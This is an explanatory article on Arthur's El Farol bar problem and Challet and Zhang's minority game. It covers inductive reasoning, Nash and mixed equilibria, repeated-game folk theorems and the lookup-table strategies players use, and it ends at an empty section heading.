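# The minority game: Challet and Zhang's version of the El Farol bar problem

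## The El Farol bar problem

The minority game is a mathematical model of people competing for a limited number of good places. In each round, an odd number of players choose simultaneously between two sides, and the players on the smaller side win. The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang published the game in 1997 as a simplification of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur had put forward in 1994 as a case where people cannot reason their way to the right choice. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have since used both models to think about traffic, computer networks and financial markets, where an option is good only while not too many others take it.

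El Farol is a real bar on Canyon Road in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In 1988 Gerry Carty, a musician from Galway, played Irish music there on Thursday nights, and the bar was unpleasant when full. Arthur (2004), in *Foreword to The Minority Game*, recalled considering each week whether to go, knowing that everyone else was considering it too. He wrote a computer program to model the situation in 1992 and presented the results to the American Economic Association in January 1994.

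### The rules and a gap in them

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagines 100 people who decide independently each week whether to go to the bar. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They cannot talk to each other beforehand, earlier visits do not affect anyone's wish to go again, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people to come and stays at home if they expect more than 60.

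This leaves out the person who expects exactly 60. Later authors filled the gap in different ways. Martin Shubik counts an evening with 60 people as pleasant, while Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, keeps people at home if they expect 60. The choice matters little, since it only moves the ideal attendance from 60 to 59. In his preprint of the paper, Arthur adds that a crowded and an uncrowded evening need not differ greatly in value, as long as people prefer staying home to a crowded bar and an uncrowded bar to staying home.

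### Why people cannot share a forecast

Suppose everyone trusts the same forecasting method. If it predicts 30 people, all 100 go, and if it predicts 80, nobody goes, so the forecast is wrong either way. A forecast of exactly 60 is also wrong, because everyone would make the same choice and either all go or all stay home. Arthur later compared this to the Liar's Paradox in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, because the expectation produces the outcome that contradicts it. So people's expectations have to differ.

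Even if forecasts were not self-defeating, many sensible forecasting models would fit a few months of attendance figures, and nobody could tell which of them the others were using.

Arthur used the bar problem to challenge "rational expectations", a standard assumption in economics. It holds that everyone uses the same forecasting method, one whose forecasts come true when everybody acts on them. The assumption had worked well in the cases economists had studied, but it bothered Arthur because one person who got the forecast wrong would shift the outcome and give everyone else a reason to depart from the method too. In the bar problem, no such method could exist.

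Arthur explains how people choose by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. Deductive reasoning derives a conclusion by strict logic from complete and well-defined premises. A person can play perfect tic-tac-toe this way, but not perfect chess, because the game is too large for a human mind. The bar problem is small, but it lacks complete premises, because the best choice depends on what the others believe, and their beliefs depend on their guesses about everyone else. In an earlier working paper, *On Learning and Adaptation in the Economy*, Arthur wrote of a "problem complexity boundary" past which deduction breaks down.

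Past that boundary, he argued, people reason inductively. They look for patterns in what has happened so far, keep several working hypotheses in mind, act on the one with the best record, and drop those that keep failing. For example, a chess player might think that an opponent's position resembles a famous old game and plan the next few moves on that basis. The player has no proof that the hypothesis is correct and keeps it because it has worked, so the player usually abandons it only after a run of failures.

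### The objection from game theory

The economist who discussed Arthur's paper at the 1994 meeting was irritated by it. He pointed out that the problem had a solution, in which the bar-goers toss coins. His point relies on three terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "go". A mixed strategy makes each choice with a fixed probability, such as "go with probability 0.6". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own.

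Ann Maria Bell (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment*, worked out the equilibria for a single night at the bar, treating a crowd of 60 as comfortable. Any outcome in which exactly 60 people go is a pure-strategy equilibrium, because those 60 enjoy themselves and anyone who joined them would find the bar crowded. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways of choosing the 60, and people have no way to tell from the problem which group they belong to.

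There is only one equilibrium in which everyone goes to the bar with the same probability. That probability depends on how much people value the different evenings. In Bell's example, where a good evening is worth 2.02, a night at home 1.02 and a crowded bar 0, it is 0.6. Going and staying home must be equally attractive on average, or people would not be willing to choose at random, so on average everyone is no better off than if they stayed home every week. Bell calculates that they would all do better by going with a probability of about 0.5, but this is not stable, because any one of them would then gain by going more often.

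Arthur had considered the mixed equilibrium, but it did not change his view of the problem. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, so writing the problem as a game guarantees a solution. He was interested in how economists should proceed when people have no way to deduce one. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Willemien Kets similarly argues that classical game theory assumes players will reach an equilibrium, although it is far from clear that they would, even when they face the bar decision every Thursday.

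Still, Arthur's statement that the problem has no correct forecasting model is too strong. His argument rules out only a shared forecast of a definite number. Zambrano points out that people can share a probabilistic forecast, and that the mixed equilibria are forecasts of this kind. If everyone expects everyone else to go with probability 0.6, and does the same, nobody's expectation is wrong.

Volker Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, goes further and defends forecasts of a definite attendance, provided they need only be nearly right. In his model, enjoyment varies smoothly with the size of the crowd, so at some level of attendance people do not care whether they go or stay home. If everyone forecasts that level, any number of them may go, so the forecast can be correct to within one person. I don't find this a fully satisfying reply to Arthur, because the forecast does not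 determine which of the 100 indifferent people should go. Böhm also shows that a forecast of zero attendance can be self-fulfilling. If people would rather be at home than alone in the bar, and all expect that nobody will come, nobody comes.

### Arthur's simulation

Arthur tested his idea by simulating the bar with 100 artificial bar-goers, or agents. Each agent had its own set of predictors, which are rules for forecasting next week's attendance from past figures. Arthur wrote several dozen predictors, copied each many times, and dealt them out at random, giving every agent 6, 12 or 23 depending on the experiment. Suppose attendance over the last eight weeks, oldest first, was 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Some of his predictors would then give the following forecasts.

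| Predictor | Forecast | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | goes |
| Mirror image of last week around 50 | 65 | stays |
| Average of the last four weeks | 38 | goes |
| Trend of the last eight weeks | 29 | goes |
| Same as two weeks ago (detects a two-week cycle) | 22 | goes |
| Same as five weeks ago (detects a five-week cycle) | 76 | stays |

(Arthur's paper gives 49 as the four-week average, but 49 is the average of all eight weeks.) He gave only examples like these and never specified the full range of predictors, as Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol*.

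Each week an agent consults whichever of its predictors has been the most accurate so far, which Arthur calls its active predictor, and goes or stays accordingly. Then it learns the true attendance and updates the record of every predictor it holds, including those it did not use. Zambrano, who obtained Arthur's original code, gives the formula:

U(t) = λ U(t−1) + (1 − λ) |forecast − attendance|

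Here U is a predictor's running error, the vertical bars mean the size of the miss regardless of direction, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly old errors fade. With λ at 0.9, a running error of 10 becomes 11 after a miss of 20. The agent uses the predictor with the lowest running error. This error measures how close the forecasts came, not whether they led to the right choice. When 62 people turn up, a forecast of 58 has a much smaller error than a forecast of 90, although an agent using the first would go to a crowded bar and an agent using the second would stay home.

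Nothing in the program is random after Arthur assigns the predictors and sets the starting figures. Attendance still fluctuated from week to week, but its average settled at 60 in every experiment. On average, 40% of the active predictors forecast above 60 and 60% below. Zambrano notes that the average attendance and this split are the same finding, since the agents who forecast fewer than 60 are the ones who go. The proportions held steady, but the set of active predictors never stopped changing. Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go.

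### What holds the average near 60

In Arthur's explanation, if 70% of the active predictors forecast more than 60 for some time, only about 30 people come each week. The high forecasts are then wrong and any forecasts near 30 are accurate, so agents switch to the low forecasts and more of them go. The reverse happens when too many forecasts are low. The predictors Arthur gave the agents needed some variety, though they did not need to be balanced at the start. If every predictor always forecast fewer than 60, all 100 agents would come every week.

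Arthur noted that the same split is a Nash equilibrium if each agent chooses its forecast at random, high with probability 0.4 and low with probability 0.6, but he did not think this explained how agents with such simple rules could reach it. He admitted that making his own argument mathematically exact "appears to be nontrivial".

Ten years later, Zambrano worked out much of the mathematics. He showed that Arthur's agents behave as if they form beliefs from past attendance, giving recent weeks the most weight, and then choose the best forecast given those beliefs. Game theorists had already studied this kind of learning. He also proved that in any mixed equilibrium of the forecasting game, the median attendance is exactly 60 and the mean is within one of 60. When he ran Arthur's code for 10,000 weeks, the median was 60 and the mean was 59.07.

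The standard deviation of attendance in that run, roughly its typical distance from the average, was 12.8. If 100 people each choose at random and independently, and about 60 come on average, the standard deviation cannot be more than about 4.9, whatever their individual probabilities. So the equilibrium matches the middle of the distribution, but attendance varied more than twice as much with learning agents as it would with people choosing at random. Attendance also crossed its median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 expected in random order, so busy and quiet weeks usually alternated. This seems at odds with Arthur's report that agents quickly "arbitraged" cycles away, that is, eliminated them by acting on them. Physicists later considered the pull towards 60 nearly trivial and made the size of the swings their main question.

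Arthur said he would be surprised if cleverer predictors changed his results qualitatively. Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999) tested this in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*. They gave each agent ten forecasting formulas, each a weighted sum of up to ten past attendance figures. Ten times before each week, the agent made a randomly altered copy of each formula and kept the ten of the twenty that best fitted the last 12 weeks. Over 300 trials of 982 weeks, mean attendance after the early weeks was 56.3, and no trial settled around 60. In a typical trial, the standard deviation of attendance was 17.6.

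Fogel and his co-authors take this as a refutation of Arthur, because attendance was chaotic rather than stable. I think they overstate the contrast. Weekly attendance never settled down in Arthur's own program either, and their standard deviation of 17.6 shows the same fluctuation on a larger scale than the 12.8 Zambrano found there. Their experiment does undermine the idea that average attendance must be 60 however the agents forecast, and it gives no support to the hope that better forecasters would fill the bar more evenly.

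### Did Huberman and Hogg get there first?

Some writers credit Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg with formulating and solving the bar problem in 1988, under another name. Huberman later described the model in a paper with Michael Youssefmir, *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, so one can check. Agents in a computer system choose between two resources, each of which typically pays less as more agents use it. From time to time an agent reconsiders and moves to the resource that looks better. If f is the fraction of agents using the first resource, α the rate at which agents reconsider, and ρ the probability that an agent who reconsiders prefers the first resource, then

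df/dt = −α (f − ρ)

When information arrives late, ρ depends on how full the resources were some time ago. Agents then crowd into a resource that used to be empty, and usage can oscillate or become chaotic. In 1991 Hogg and Huberman let agents choose among different ways of using old information, and the more successful ways spread. They found that a wide enough variety of these stabilized the system.

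Hogg and Huberman's 1988 model resembles Arthur's bar problem and came earlier, but it has no threshold like the one at which a good evening at the bar turns into a bad one. Its agents also compare the payoffs of two resources instead of keeping private sets of attendance predictors. Hogg and Huberman wanted to control a distributed computer system, whereas Arthur wanted to show economists a problem that deduction could not solve.

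By Arthur's account, economists did not quite know what to make of the El Farol problem. The physicist Per Bak, his colleague at Santa Fe, did, and began faxing the manuscript to friends in physics. Among the physicists who took up the problem were Challet and Zhang, who turned it into a game, something Arthur had resisted doing. People have also continued to adapt the original problem. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) still starts from Arthur's bar, with its threshold and its predictors.

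## The minority rule and why most players lose each round

In Arthur's problem, staying home is worth the same no matter how many people do it. Challet and Zhang made the two options symmetric in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. The number of players, N, is odd, and the smaller side wins. If 101 people play and 40 choose left, those 40 win and the other 61 lose.

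Physicists usually label the sides +1 and −1. Player i's choice is a number, a_i, and the net attendance A is the sum of all N choices. In the example, with +1 for the left, A = 40 − 61 = −21. The sign of A shows which side is larger, and its size, |A|, is the difference between the two headcounts. The smaller side therefore has (N − |A|)/2 players and the larger side has (N + |A|)/2.

### What the winners get

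Challet and Zhang gave every winner one point and every loser nothing. Some authors also fine each loser a point, which changes the scores but gives nobody a reason to choose differently. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, worked with a linear payoff instead:

payoff to player i = −a_i A

When A is −21, each of the 40 players on +1 gains 21 and each of the 61 players on −1 loses 21, for a total of 40 × 21 − 61 × 21 = −441, which is −A². The total is always −A², because the payoffs −a_i A add up to −A times the sum of the players' choices, and that sum is A. So the players as a group always lose, and they lose far more when the split is lopsided.

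| Headcounts | Size of A | Total with one point per winner | Total with the linear payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 51 | 1 | 50 | −1 |
| 40 and 61 | 21 | 40 | −441 |
| 1 and 100 | 99 | 1 | −9,801 |
| 0 and 101 | 101 | 0 | −10,201 |

Under both payoffs, the group's total is highest when the split is closest, but a lone winner gets one point under Challet and Zhang's rule and 99 under the linear one. Marsili and colleagues found that the group's behavior is qualitatively the same under either payoff. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, reports that this is true of most predictions, as long as a side's payoff falls as more people choose it.

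The payoff can still affect how players split between the two sides. Challet and Zhang also tried giving each winner N/x − 2 points, rounded to a whole number, where N is the number of players and x is the number of winners. With 1,001 players, members of a winning side larger than 400 get nothing. In their simulation of this payoff, the distribution of headcounts had two peaks.

### Why a majority can never win a round

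The sum of an odd number of +1s and −1s is odd, so |A| is at least 1. The smaller side has (N − |A|)/2 players, so it never has more than (N − 1)/2. With 101 players, at least 51 lose each round. This is true however well they play, so the fact that most players lose doesn't show that they chose badly.

An even number of players could split equally, leaving no minority. Kets and Voorneveld (2007) give this as their reason for keeping N odd in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) allows ties. Winners gain 1, losers lose 1, and everyone gets 0 in a tie, which the paper calls a "rare event". But if 100 players choose by tossing coins, they tie in about 8% of rounds, and ten players tie in about a quarter.

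An odd N also ensures that some players lose every round. With an even N, the players could split equally. Under these rules nobody loses in a tie, and nobody wants to switch sides, because anyone who did would join the larger side and be penalized.

### Losing together, and the lack of a best side

Arthur's reason why people cannot share a forecast also applies to the minority game, but it is separate from this arithmetic. If all 101 players follow the rule "choose the side that won last time", they all end up on the same side and lose. The arithmetic requires only 51 losers, and the players could avoid this outcome by following different rules.

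They could even avoid it while sharing a rule, as long as the rule does not lead everyone to make the same choice. Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, designed a rule of this kind for players who know the exact headcounts. With N = 2M + 1 players, the closest split is M against M + 1. Players on the smaller side stay there. If the larger side has M + 1 + Δ players, each of them switches with a probability of about Δ/M, so about Δ of them move. The number who move varies by chance, which leaves an excess of roughly the square root of Δ. An excess of 100 shrinks to about 10 in one round and to about 3 in the next. With the right switching probability, no single player can expect to do better in the next round by ignoring the rule.

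People also explain the losses by saying that neither side is the best choice. Marsili and colleagues argue that if one side were best, everybody would choose it and lose. Their conclusion is right, but it follows from symmetry alone, without predicting what players would do. If +1 were better regardless of what the others chose, swapping the labels would show that −1 was better too, which is impossible. A player's choice still matters in a particular round, since someone who knows that 60 of the other 100 players will choose +1 should choose −1.

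In the El Farol problem, a majority can be satisfied. If 59 of Arthur's 100 people go to the bar, they all have a good evening. A shared forecast is still self-defeating, as it is in the minority game, so that property doesn't depend on most players losing. The bar problem is also not symmetric, because only one of its options can become crowded.

*Minority game with arbitrary cutoffs*, by Johnson, Hui and colleagues, studies a version of the bar problem in which people who stay home on a crowded night have also chosen correctly. If the bar is pleasant with up to L of N people, then at most L people can be right by going and at most N − L − 1 by staying home. For 101 people and L = 50, both limits are 50, which gives the minority game. For 100 people and L = 59, they are 59 and 40. Challet points out in *Minority mechanisms in models of agents learning collectively a resource level* that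 there is no reason beyond symmetry and simplicity to set the number of good places at half the number of players.

### How a majority can win most of the time

Most players lose each round, but that doesn't mean most players lose most of the time. For example, five players, Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve, could repeat the following three rounds.

| Round | Smaller side (wins) | Larger side (loses) |
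|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Ben | Cal, Dee, Eve |
| 2 | Ben, Cal | Ann, Dee, Eve |
| 3 | Cal, Ann | Ben, Dee, Eve |

Ann, Ben and Cal each win two rounds in three, while Dee and Eve never win. Three of the five players therefore win more often than they lose, even though only two win each round.

The same scheme works for any odd N. Two players always lose, and the other N − 2 take turns filling the (N − 1)/2 winning places. Each of these N − 2 players wins a fraction (N − 1)/(2(N − 2)) of the rounds, which is more than half. With 101 players, 99 of them can each win 50 of every 99 rounds.

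At most N − 2 players can win more than half the time. No more than (N − 1)/2 players win each round, so the players' win rates cannot add up to more than (N − 1)/2. If N − 1 players each won more than half the time, their win rates would exceed that total. Because of the same limit, the average win rate across all players can never be above (N − 1)/(2N), which is 40% for five players and 49.5% for 101.

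Neither Dee nor Eve can gain by deviating alone. If Dee joins Ann and Ben in round 1, their side becomes the larger one and she still loses. The schedule continues whatever she does, so she cannot improve her later rounds either. Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, in *A Minority Game with Bounded Recall*, use this argument in a three-player game to show that any fixed sequence of one-round equilibria is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

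Dee and Eve could do better if they cooperated. When Dee joins Ann and Ben, the winners are Cal and Eve, so Dee has lost nothing and Eve has gained a point. Eve can do the same for Dee in the next round. If two players always take opposite sides, exactly one of them wins each round. Marsili and colleagues describe a contract in which two players toss a coin to decide who takes which side. Each wins half the time, and under the linear payoff their scores cancel out. If all the players but one paired up like this, every round would have the closest possible split. The rules prevent this pairing by forbidding communication.

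### The equilibria of a single round

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching sides alone. If no one chooses at random, the Nash equilibria of the minority game are exactly the splits in which the two sides differ by one player (|A| = 1).

When 101 players split 50 to 51, no one gains by switching sides, so the split is an equilibrium. A winner who switches joins the larger side and loses, and a loser who switches makes the other side the larger one and loses again. A split of 49 to 52, or any wider split, is not an equilibrium because a loser who switches joins a side that is still the smaller one and wins.

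There are many of these equilibria. With three players, six of the eight possible combinations of choices are equilibria, all except the two unanimous ones. With five players, 20 of the 32 combinations are equilibria. With 101 players, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ equilibria, or about 16% of all combinations.

Losers in these equilibria are indifferent between switching and staying. If one of them switches, the result is another equilibrium with different winners. Kets and Voorneveld proved that a series of such switches can lead from any of these equilibria to any other.

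They also worked out all the equilibria in which some players choose at random. These fall into two groups:

- One player chooses at random and the others divide equally between the two sides. The odd player out can use any probability at all, because whichever side they join becomes the larger one. They decide who wins but always lose.
- Three or more players choose at random, and fewer than (N − 1)/2 players are fixed on each side. All the random players must use the same probability, and it depends on how many fixed players each side has.

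There is no equilibrium with exactly two random players. One side would already have at least (N − 1)/2 fixed players, so a random player would always lose there and would do better to choose the other side. Kets and Voorneveld assumed a payoff that always falls as a side fills up, which is not true of the one-point rule. But *Discounted and Finitely Repeated Minority Games with Public Signals* (Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini, 2007) gives the same two families for that rule.

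If there are no fixed players, the only equilibrium in which all players behave alike is for everyone to choose each side with probability one half. When the others choose this way, each side is equally likely to be the smaller one, so a player gains nothing by favouring either.

In equilibria with both fixed and random players, a player who always chooses the same side keeps an advantage over those who choose at random. Challet and Zhang considered a player who does this in the hope of winning half the time, and argued that the others would notice the imbalance and adapt until the advantage disappeared. But in equilibrium, the others' adaptation leaves the fixed player's side less crowded. Suppose that Ann always chooses −1 and the other four players choose at random. With one point per winner, the four must each choose +1 with probability of about 0.65. Ann then wins with probability 0.57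 and each of the others with probability 0.28, which is less than the 0.31 they would have if all five tossed coins. With 101 players, the fixed player wins about 50% of the time and the others about 46%.

### How many players win with coin tosses

If 101 players reach one of the closest splits, 50 of them win. If they toss coins, about 46.5 win on average. Sasidevan and Dhar (2012), in *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game*, give each coin-tosser's chance of winning as

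1/2 − C(N − 1, M) / 2^N

where C(N − 1, M) is the number of ways of choosing M of the other N − 1 players. The formula is easier to understand from one player's point of view. The other 100 players may divide unevenly, and then a coin toss puts the player on the smaller side half the time. But if the others divide 50–50, which happens in about 8% of rounds, the player's own choice creates the majority and they lose on either side. Half of that 8% is missing from their chance of winning, which is therefore about 46%.

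| Players | Winners in a closest split | Average winners with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 101 | 50 | 46.5 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 487.9 |

The number of wasted places grows with the number of players, but more slowly, so the share of players who win gets closer to one half. Coin-tossing looks worse under the linear payoff, where the players' combined loss is A². This averages N when players toss coins, so 101 coin-tossers lose a total of 101 on average, while they would lose only 1 in the closest possible split.

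The coin toss is the least efficient of the equilibria in this table, but it is the easiest to find. Kets explains that players cannot tell which of the closest splits to aim for, because no split stands out and none is better for everybody. They can work out the coin-toss equilibrium because they are all in the same position. However, each could earn more by outguessing the others, so they may look for patterns in past rounds instead.

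Chmura, Güth and colleagues (2010) analysed the game with three players in *The Minority of Three-Game*. They applied John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory for selecting one equilibrium when a game has several, and it selected the one in which each player tosses a coin. Each player then wins with probability 1/4, so a round has a winner with probability 3/4, although every round could have one.

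### What changes when the game repeats

If no one switches after the closest possible split, the same majority loses every round. Dhar and colleagues call this "very unfair". A loser cannot expect to gain in the next round by switching, but may still want to upset the arrangement for a chance of winning later. The winners can foresee this and may want to switch too.

Sasidevan and Dhar think that the trouble lies in the definition of Nash equilibrium, which has each loser assume that the other losers will not change their behaviour. They propose the co-action equilibrium instead, in which players realise that everyone else on their side is in the same position and will reason as they do. Each therefore chooses the switching probability that would be best if all of them used it. With five players who care only about the next round, this still leads to coin tossing. If the players give enough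 weight to later rounds, then after a 3–2 split the winners stay and the losers switch with some probability. With three players, the average win rate rises from 1/4 towards the maximum of 1/3 as they give later rounds more weight.

This solution depends on the strong assumption that equally rational players all reason alike. Without it, a loser who expects the other losers to switch with some probability does better by staying put and letting them leave. Sasidevan and Dhar reply that this would not work because all the losers would have the same idea. But players who choose independently do not control what the others think, so game theorists normally consider one player's deviation at a time.

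Nash equilibrium has a different weakness in the repeated game, where it rules out very few outcomes. A folk theorem is a result showing that repetition makes many outcomes stable, because players can punish each other later. Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini (2005) proved one in *A folk theorem for minority games* for the minority game with one point per winner. In their version, the game continues for ever, and the players learn only which side was larger after each round. For any list of win rates, one for each player, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players win at those rates, provided that each rate is between 0 and 1 and together they add up to at most (N − 1)/2, as the minority rule requires.

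With 101 players, an equilibrium could have 50 winners every round, or it could have everybody on the same side in almost every round and hardly anyone ever winning.

The second possibility seems absurd, because a player could simply cross to the empty side and win. The larger side would still be the same, so the others would not even know that someone had cheated. In their 2007 paper, Renault and colleagues show how to deter this. For five players, a round works as follows:

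1. Dee and Eve choose left. Ann, Ben and Cal almost always choose left as well, but each goes right with a small probability α.
2. If the left is the larger side, the players carry on with an equilibrium that they have already agreed on.
3. The right can be the larger side only if Ann, Ben and Cal all happen to go there. If it is, every player repeats their choice from that round for ever. Ann, Ben and Cal then lose every later round, and Dee and Eve win every one.

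Suppose Ann goes right on purpose. She wins this round unless Ben and Cal both go right too, which has probability α² and would make her lose for ever. With the right value of α, this small risk exactly cancels her immediate gain. Dee and Eve do better by staying on the left, since they would be the permanent winners. The punishment automatically includes the cheater, so nobody has to find out who cheated.

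Renault and colleagues place such rounds before an existing equilibrium to get as close as they like to an outcome in which nobody wins. The same method works for the other win rates if the players care enough about the future, and for a game with a fixed number of rounds if there are enough of them. The 2005 proof uses a statistical test for suspicious results, after which the players again repeat their old choices.

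Players can keep their win rates this low only if they use randomness and remember their own choices. Renault, Scarsini and Tomala show that if three players use no randomness, their win rates must add up to exactly 1 in equilibrium, because whenever all three chose the same side, one of them could switch and win without changing the announced result. If players may toss coins but can react only to the announcements, not to their own past choices, the win rates must add up to at least 1/3, however many players there are.

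## How the minority game turns the bar's history into lookup tables

Players need a record of past rounds and some rules for finding patterns in it. In Arthur's bar problem, the record is a list of attendance figures and the rules are a few dozen predictors that Arthur wrote himself. Challet and Zhang simplified both so much that one can count all the possible records and rules.

The players' record shows only which side won each round. With the two sides labeled 1 and 0, each round adds one binary digit, or bit, to the record. The players never learn the headcounts, so a 50–51 split and a 1–100 split add the same bit if the same side wins.

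Attendance at the bar converts the same way. A 1 stands for a week when fewer than 60 people came, so that going was the right choice, and a 0 stands for a crowded week. The eight weeks in the earlier example, with attendances of 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, become 01101111.

Players read only the last M bits, which form the history. With M = 3, the history after those eight weeks is 111. There are 2^M possible histories, so eight when M = 3. Three weeks of attendance figures could have 1,030,301 (101 × 101 × 101) possible combinations, because anywhere from 0 to 100 people might come each week. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013) points out that the number of possible histories stays the same however many people play. The number of possible attendance records would grow with the number of players.

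After each round, the winning side's bit joins the history on the right and the oldest bit drops off on the left. If the history is 011 and side 0 wins, the next history is 110. Each history therefore has two possible successors, one for each side that could win. Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, draw these steps as a network of arrows between histories, called a De Bruijn graph.

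### A choice for every history

A lookup table gives one choice for each possible history. Challet and Zhang printed this example for M = 3:

| History (oldest round first) | Choice |
|---|---|
| 000 | side 1 |
| 001 | side 0 |
| 010 | side 0 |
| 011 | side 1 |
| 100 | side 1 |
| 101 | side 0 |
| 110 | side 1 |
| 111 | side 0 |

A player who uses this table chooses side 1 after the history 110. Arthur's predictors forecast the attendance, which the bar-goer then compares with 60, but a lookup table maps the history directly to a side.

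Some tables amount to simple rules. If every entry is 1, the player always chooses side 1. With M = 2, the entries 0, 1, 0, 1 for the histories 00, 01, 10 and 11 mean "copy the last winner". Most tables, including the one above, are arbitrary lists that follow no simple rule and were not designed to forecast well.

However, tables cannot express every simple rule. They cannot express "move only after a very lopsided round", because the history does not record how lopsided a round was. They also cannot express "toss a coin". Challet and Zhang deliberately left out coin tossing, arguing that a player would need more bits to generate random numbers.

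### How many tables there are

A table has 2^M rows, and each row can contain either 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^M) different tables.

| Memory M | Histories, 2^M | Lookup tables, 2^(2^M) | Clearly different tables, 2^(M+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 512 |

With M = 5, two players are very unlikely to hold the same table, but this overstates how varied the players are, because many tables are almost the same. Two tables that differ in only one of their 32 rows give the same choice after the other 31 histories.

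The last column of the table comes from Challet and Zhang, in *On the Minority Game*. They measured the difference between two tables by their Hamming distance, which is the number of rows in which they disagree. They then looked for tables that stand in one of two relations to each other:

- Opposite tables disagree in every row. Two players who use them always take different sides, so their choices cancel out in the net attendance A.
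- Uncorrelated tables disagree in exactly half the rows. If all histories are equally common, a player using one of them agrees with a player using the other half the time, as two coin-tossers would.

Challet and Zhang proved that a set of mutually uncorrelated tables has at most 2^M members. Adding the opposite of each table to a set of that size gives the reduced set, which has 2^(M+1) tables, any two of which are either opposite or uncorrelated.

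They also showed how to build it. Take the uncorrelated tables for memory M − 1. Write each one twice in a row to get one new table, then write it once followed by its opposite to get another. The tables 00 and 01 for M = 1 give 0000, 0011, 0101 and 0110 for M = 2. With their opposites, these make up the reduced set of eight that Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, write out in full:

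| Table (choices after 00, 01, 10, 11) | Rule | Opposite table |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | always choose 0 | 1111 |
| 0101 | copy the last winner | 1010 |
| 0011 | copy the winner before last | 1100 |
| 0110 | choose 1 if the last two winners differed | 1001 |

The other eight tables for M = 2 have an odd number of 1s and form a second reduced set that would work equally well.

Challet and Zhang tested whether the reduced set is enough by running the game with M = 8 and two tables per player, drawn only from the 512 in a reduced set. Attendance swung by almost the same amount as when they drew from all 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ tables.

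The agreement is surprising because a player drawing from the full set will almost never get the exact opposite of somebody else's table. *The Hamming Distance in the Minority Game* gives part of the explanation. Two tables drawn at random disagree on half the histories on average, so most pairs are close to uncorrelated anyway. The rest of the explanation comes from the overlap of two tables, which is the share of rows in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. It is 1 for identical tables, 0 for uncorrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average squared overlap of two randomly drawn tables is 1/2^M for both sets, although the full set produces many small overlaps and the reduced set produces a few that are exactly 1 or −1.

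The reduced set shows when players will crowd together. Suppose 101 players hold two tables each, for a total of 202. With M = 3, the set has 16 tables, so each has about 13 holders. With M = 8, the set has 512 tables, and most have no holder. Crowding therefore depends on how the number of players compares with 2^M, not with the far larger 2^(2^M).

This reasoning assumes that all histories are equally common. Challet and Marsili found that they are when there are many players per history, but that some become more common than others when there are few players per history. Two tables that disagree in half their rows may then agree in more or fewer than half the rounds.

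### The game step by step

Before the first round, a computer program deals each player S lookup tables at random from the full set. The players keep these tables for the whole game. Every table starts with a score of zero, and the program makes up a starting history of M bits, because there are no earlier rounds to supply one. Each round then goes as follows:

1. All players read the same history.
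2. Each player picks whichever of their own tables has the highest score, and tosses a coin if there is a tie.
3. Each player makes the choice that this table gives for the current history.
4. The program counts the two sides and announces which one was smaller, without the headcounts.
5. Each player on the smaller side gets one real point.
6. Every table that named the winning side gets one virtual point, whether or not its owner used it.
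7. The winner joins the history, and the oldest bit drops off.

Each player uses the table with the most virtual points, while real points measure how well the player has done. A player's best table can have many more virtual points than the player has real points, because the player may have been using another table when the best one was right.

This scoring is simpler than Arthur's, which measured the size of each miss and gave older errors less weight. In the minority game, a table is either right or wrong, and all rounds count equally. Challet and Zhang also tried counting only the most recent rounds, which made little difference as long as the number of rounds counted was not too small compared with M.

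Players need at least two tables to adapt, as Chakraborti and colleagues note. Two may not be enough, because the program can give a player the same table twice. On average, this happens to one player in four when M = 1 and one in 256 when M = 3.

Players with two different tables often have no choice either, because two random tables have the same entry for a given history half the time. So when S = 2, about a quarter of the players can only choose 1 after that history, another quarter can only choose 0, and the scores affect only the remaining half. In a group of 101, about 25 players are therefore committed to each side before the round begins, and a large group will hardly ever end up entirely on one side.

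A player switches tables as soon as another table leads by one virtual point. In their original simulations of 1,001 players with M = 5, Challet and Zhang found that players tended to do worse as S, the number of tables per player, rose from 2 to 9. They thought the extra tables distracted players, who would switch to a table that had just moved ahead and then find that it did badly. They suggested that players might do better if they waited for a larger lead before switching.

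Arthur imagined people discarding hypotheses that kept failing, but players in the minority game can only leave a failing table unused. In a separate experiment, Challet and Zhang let the tables change. From time to time they replaced the worst player with a copy of the best one, set the copy's scores to zero and sometimes gave it one new table. The swings in attendance became smaller. When they never gave the copies new tables, the swings became enormous.

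### The rules as formulas

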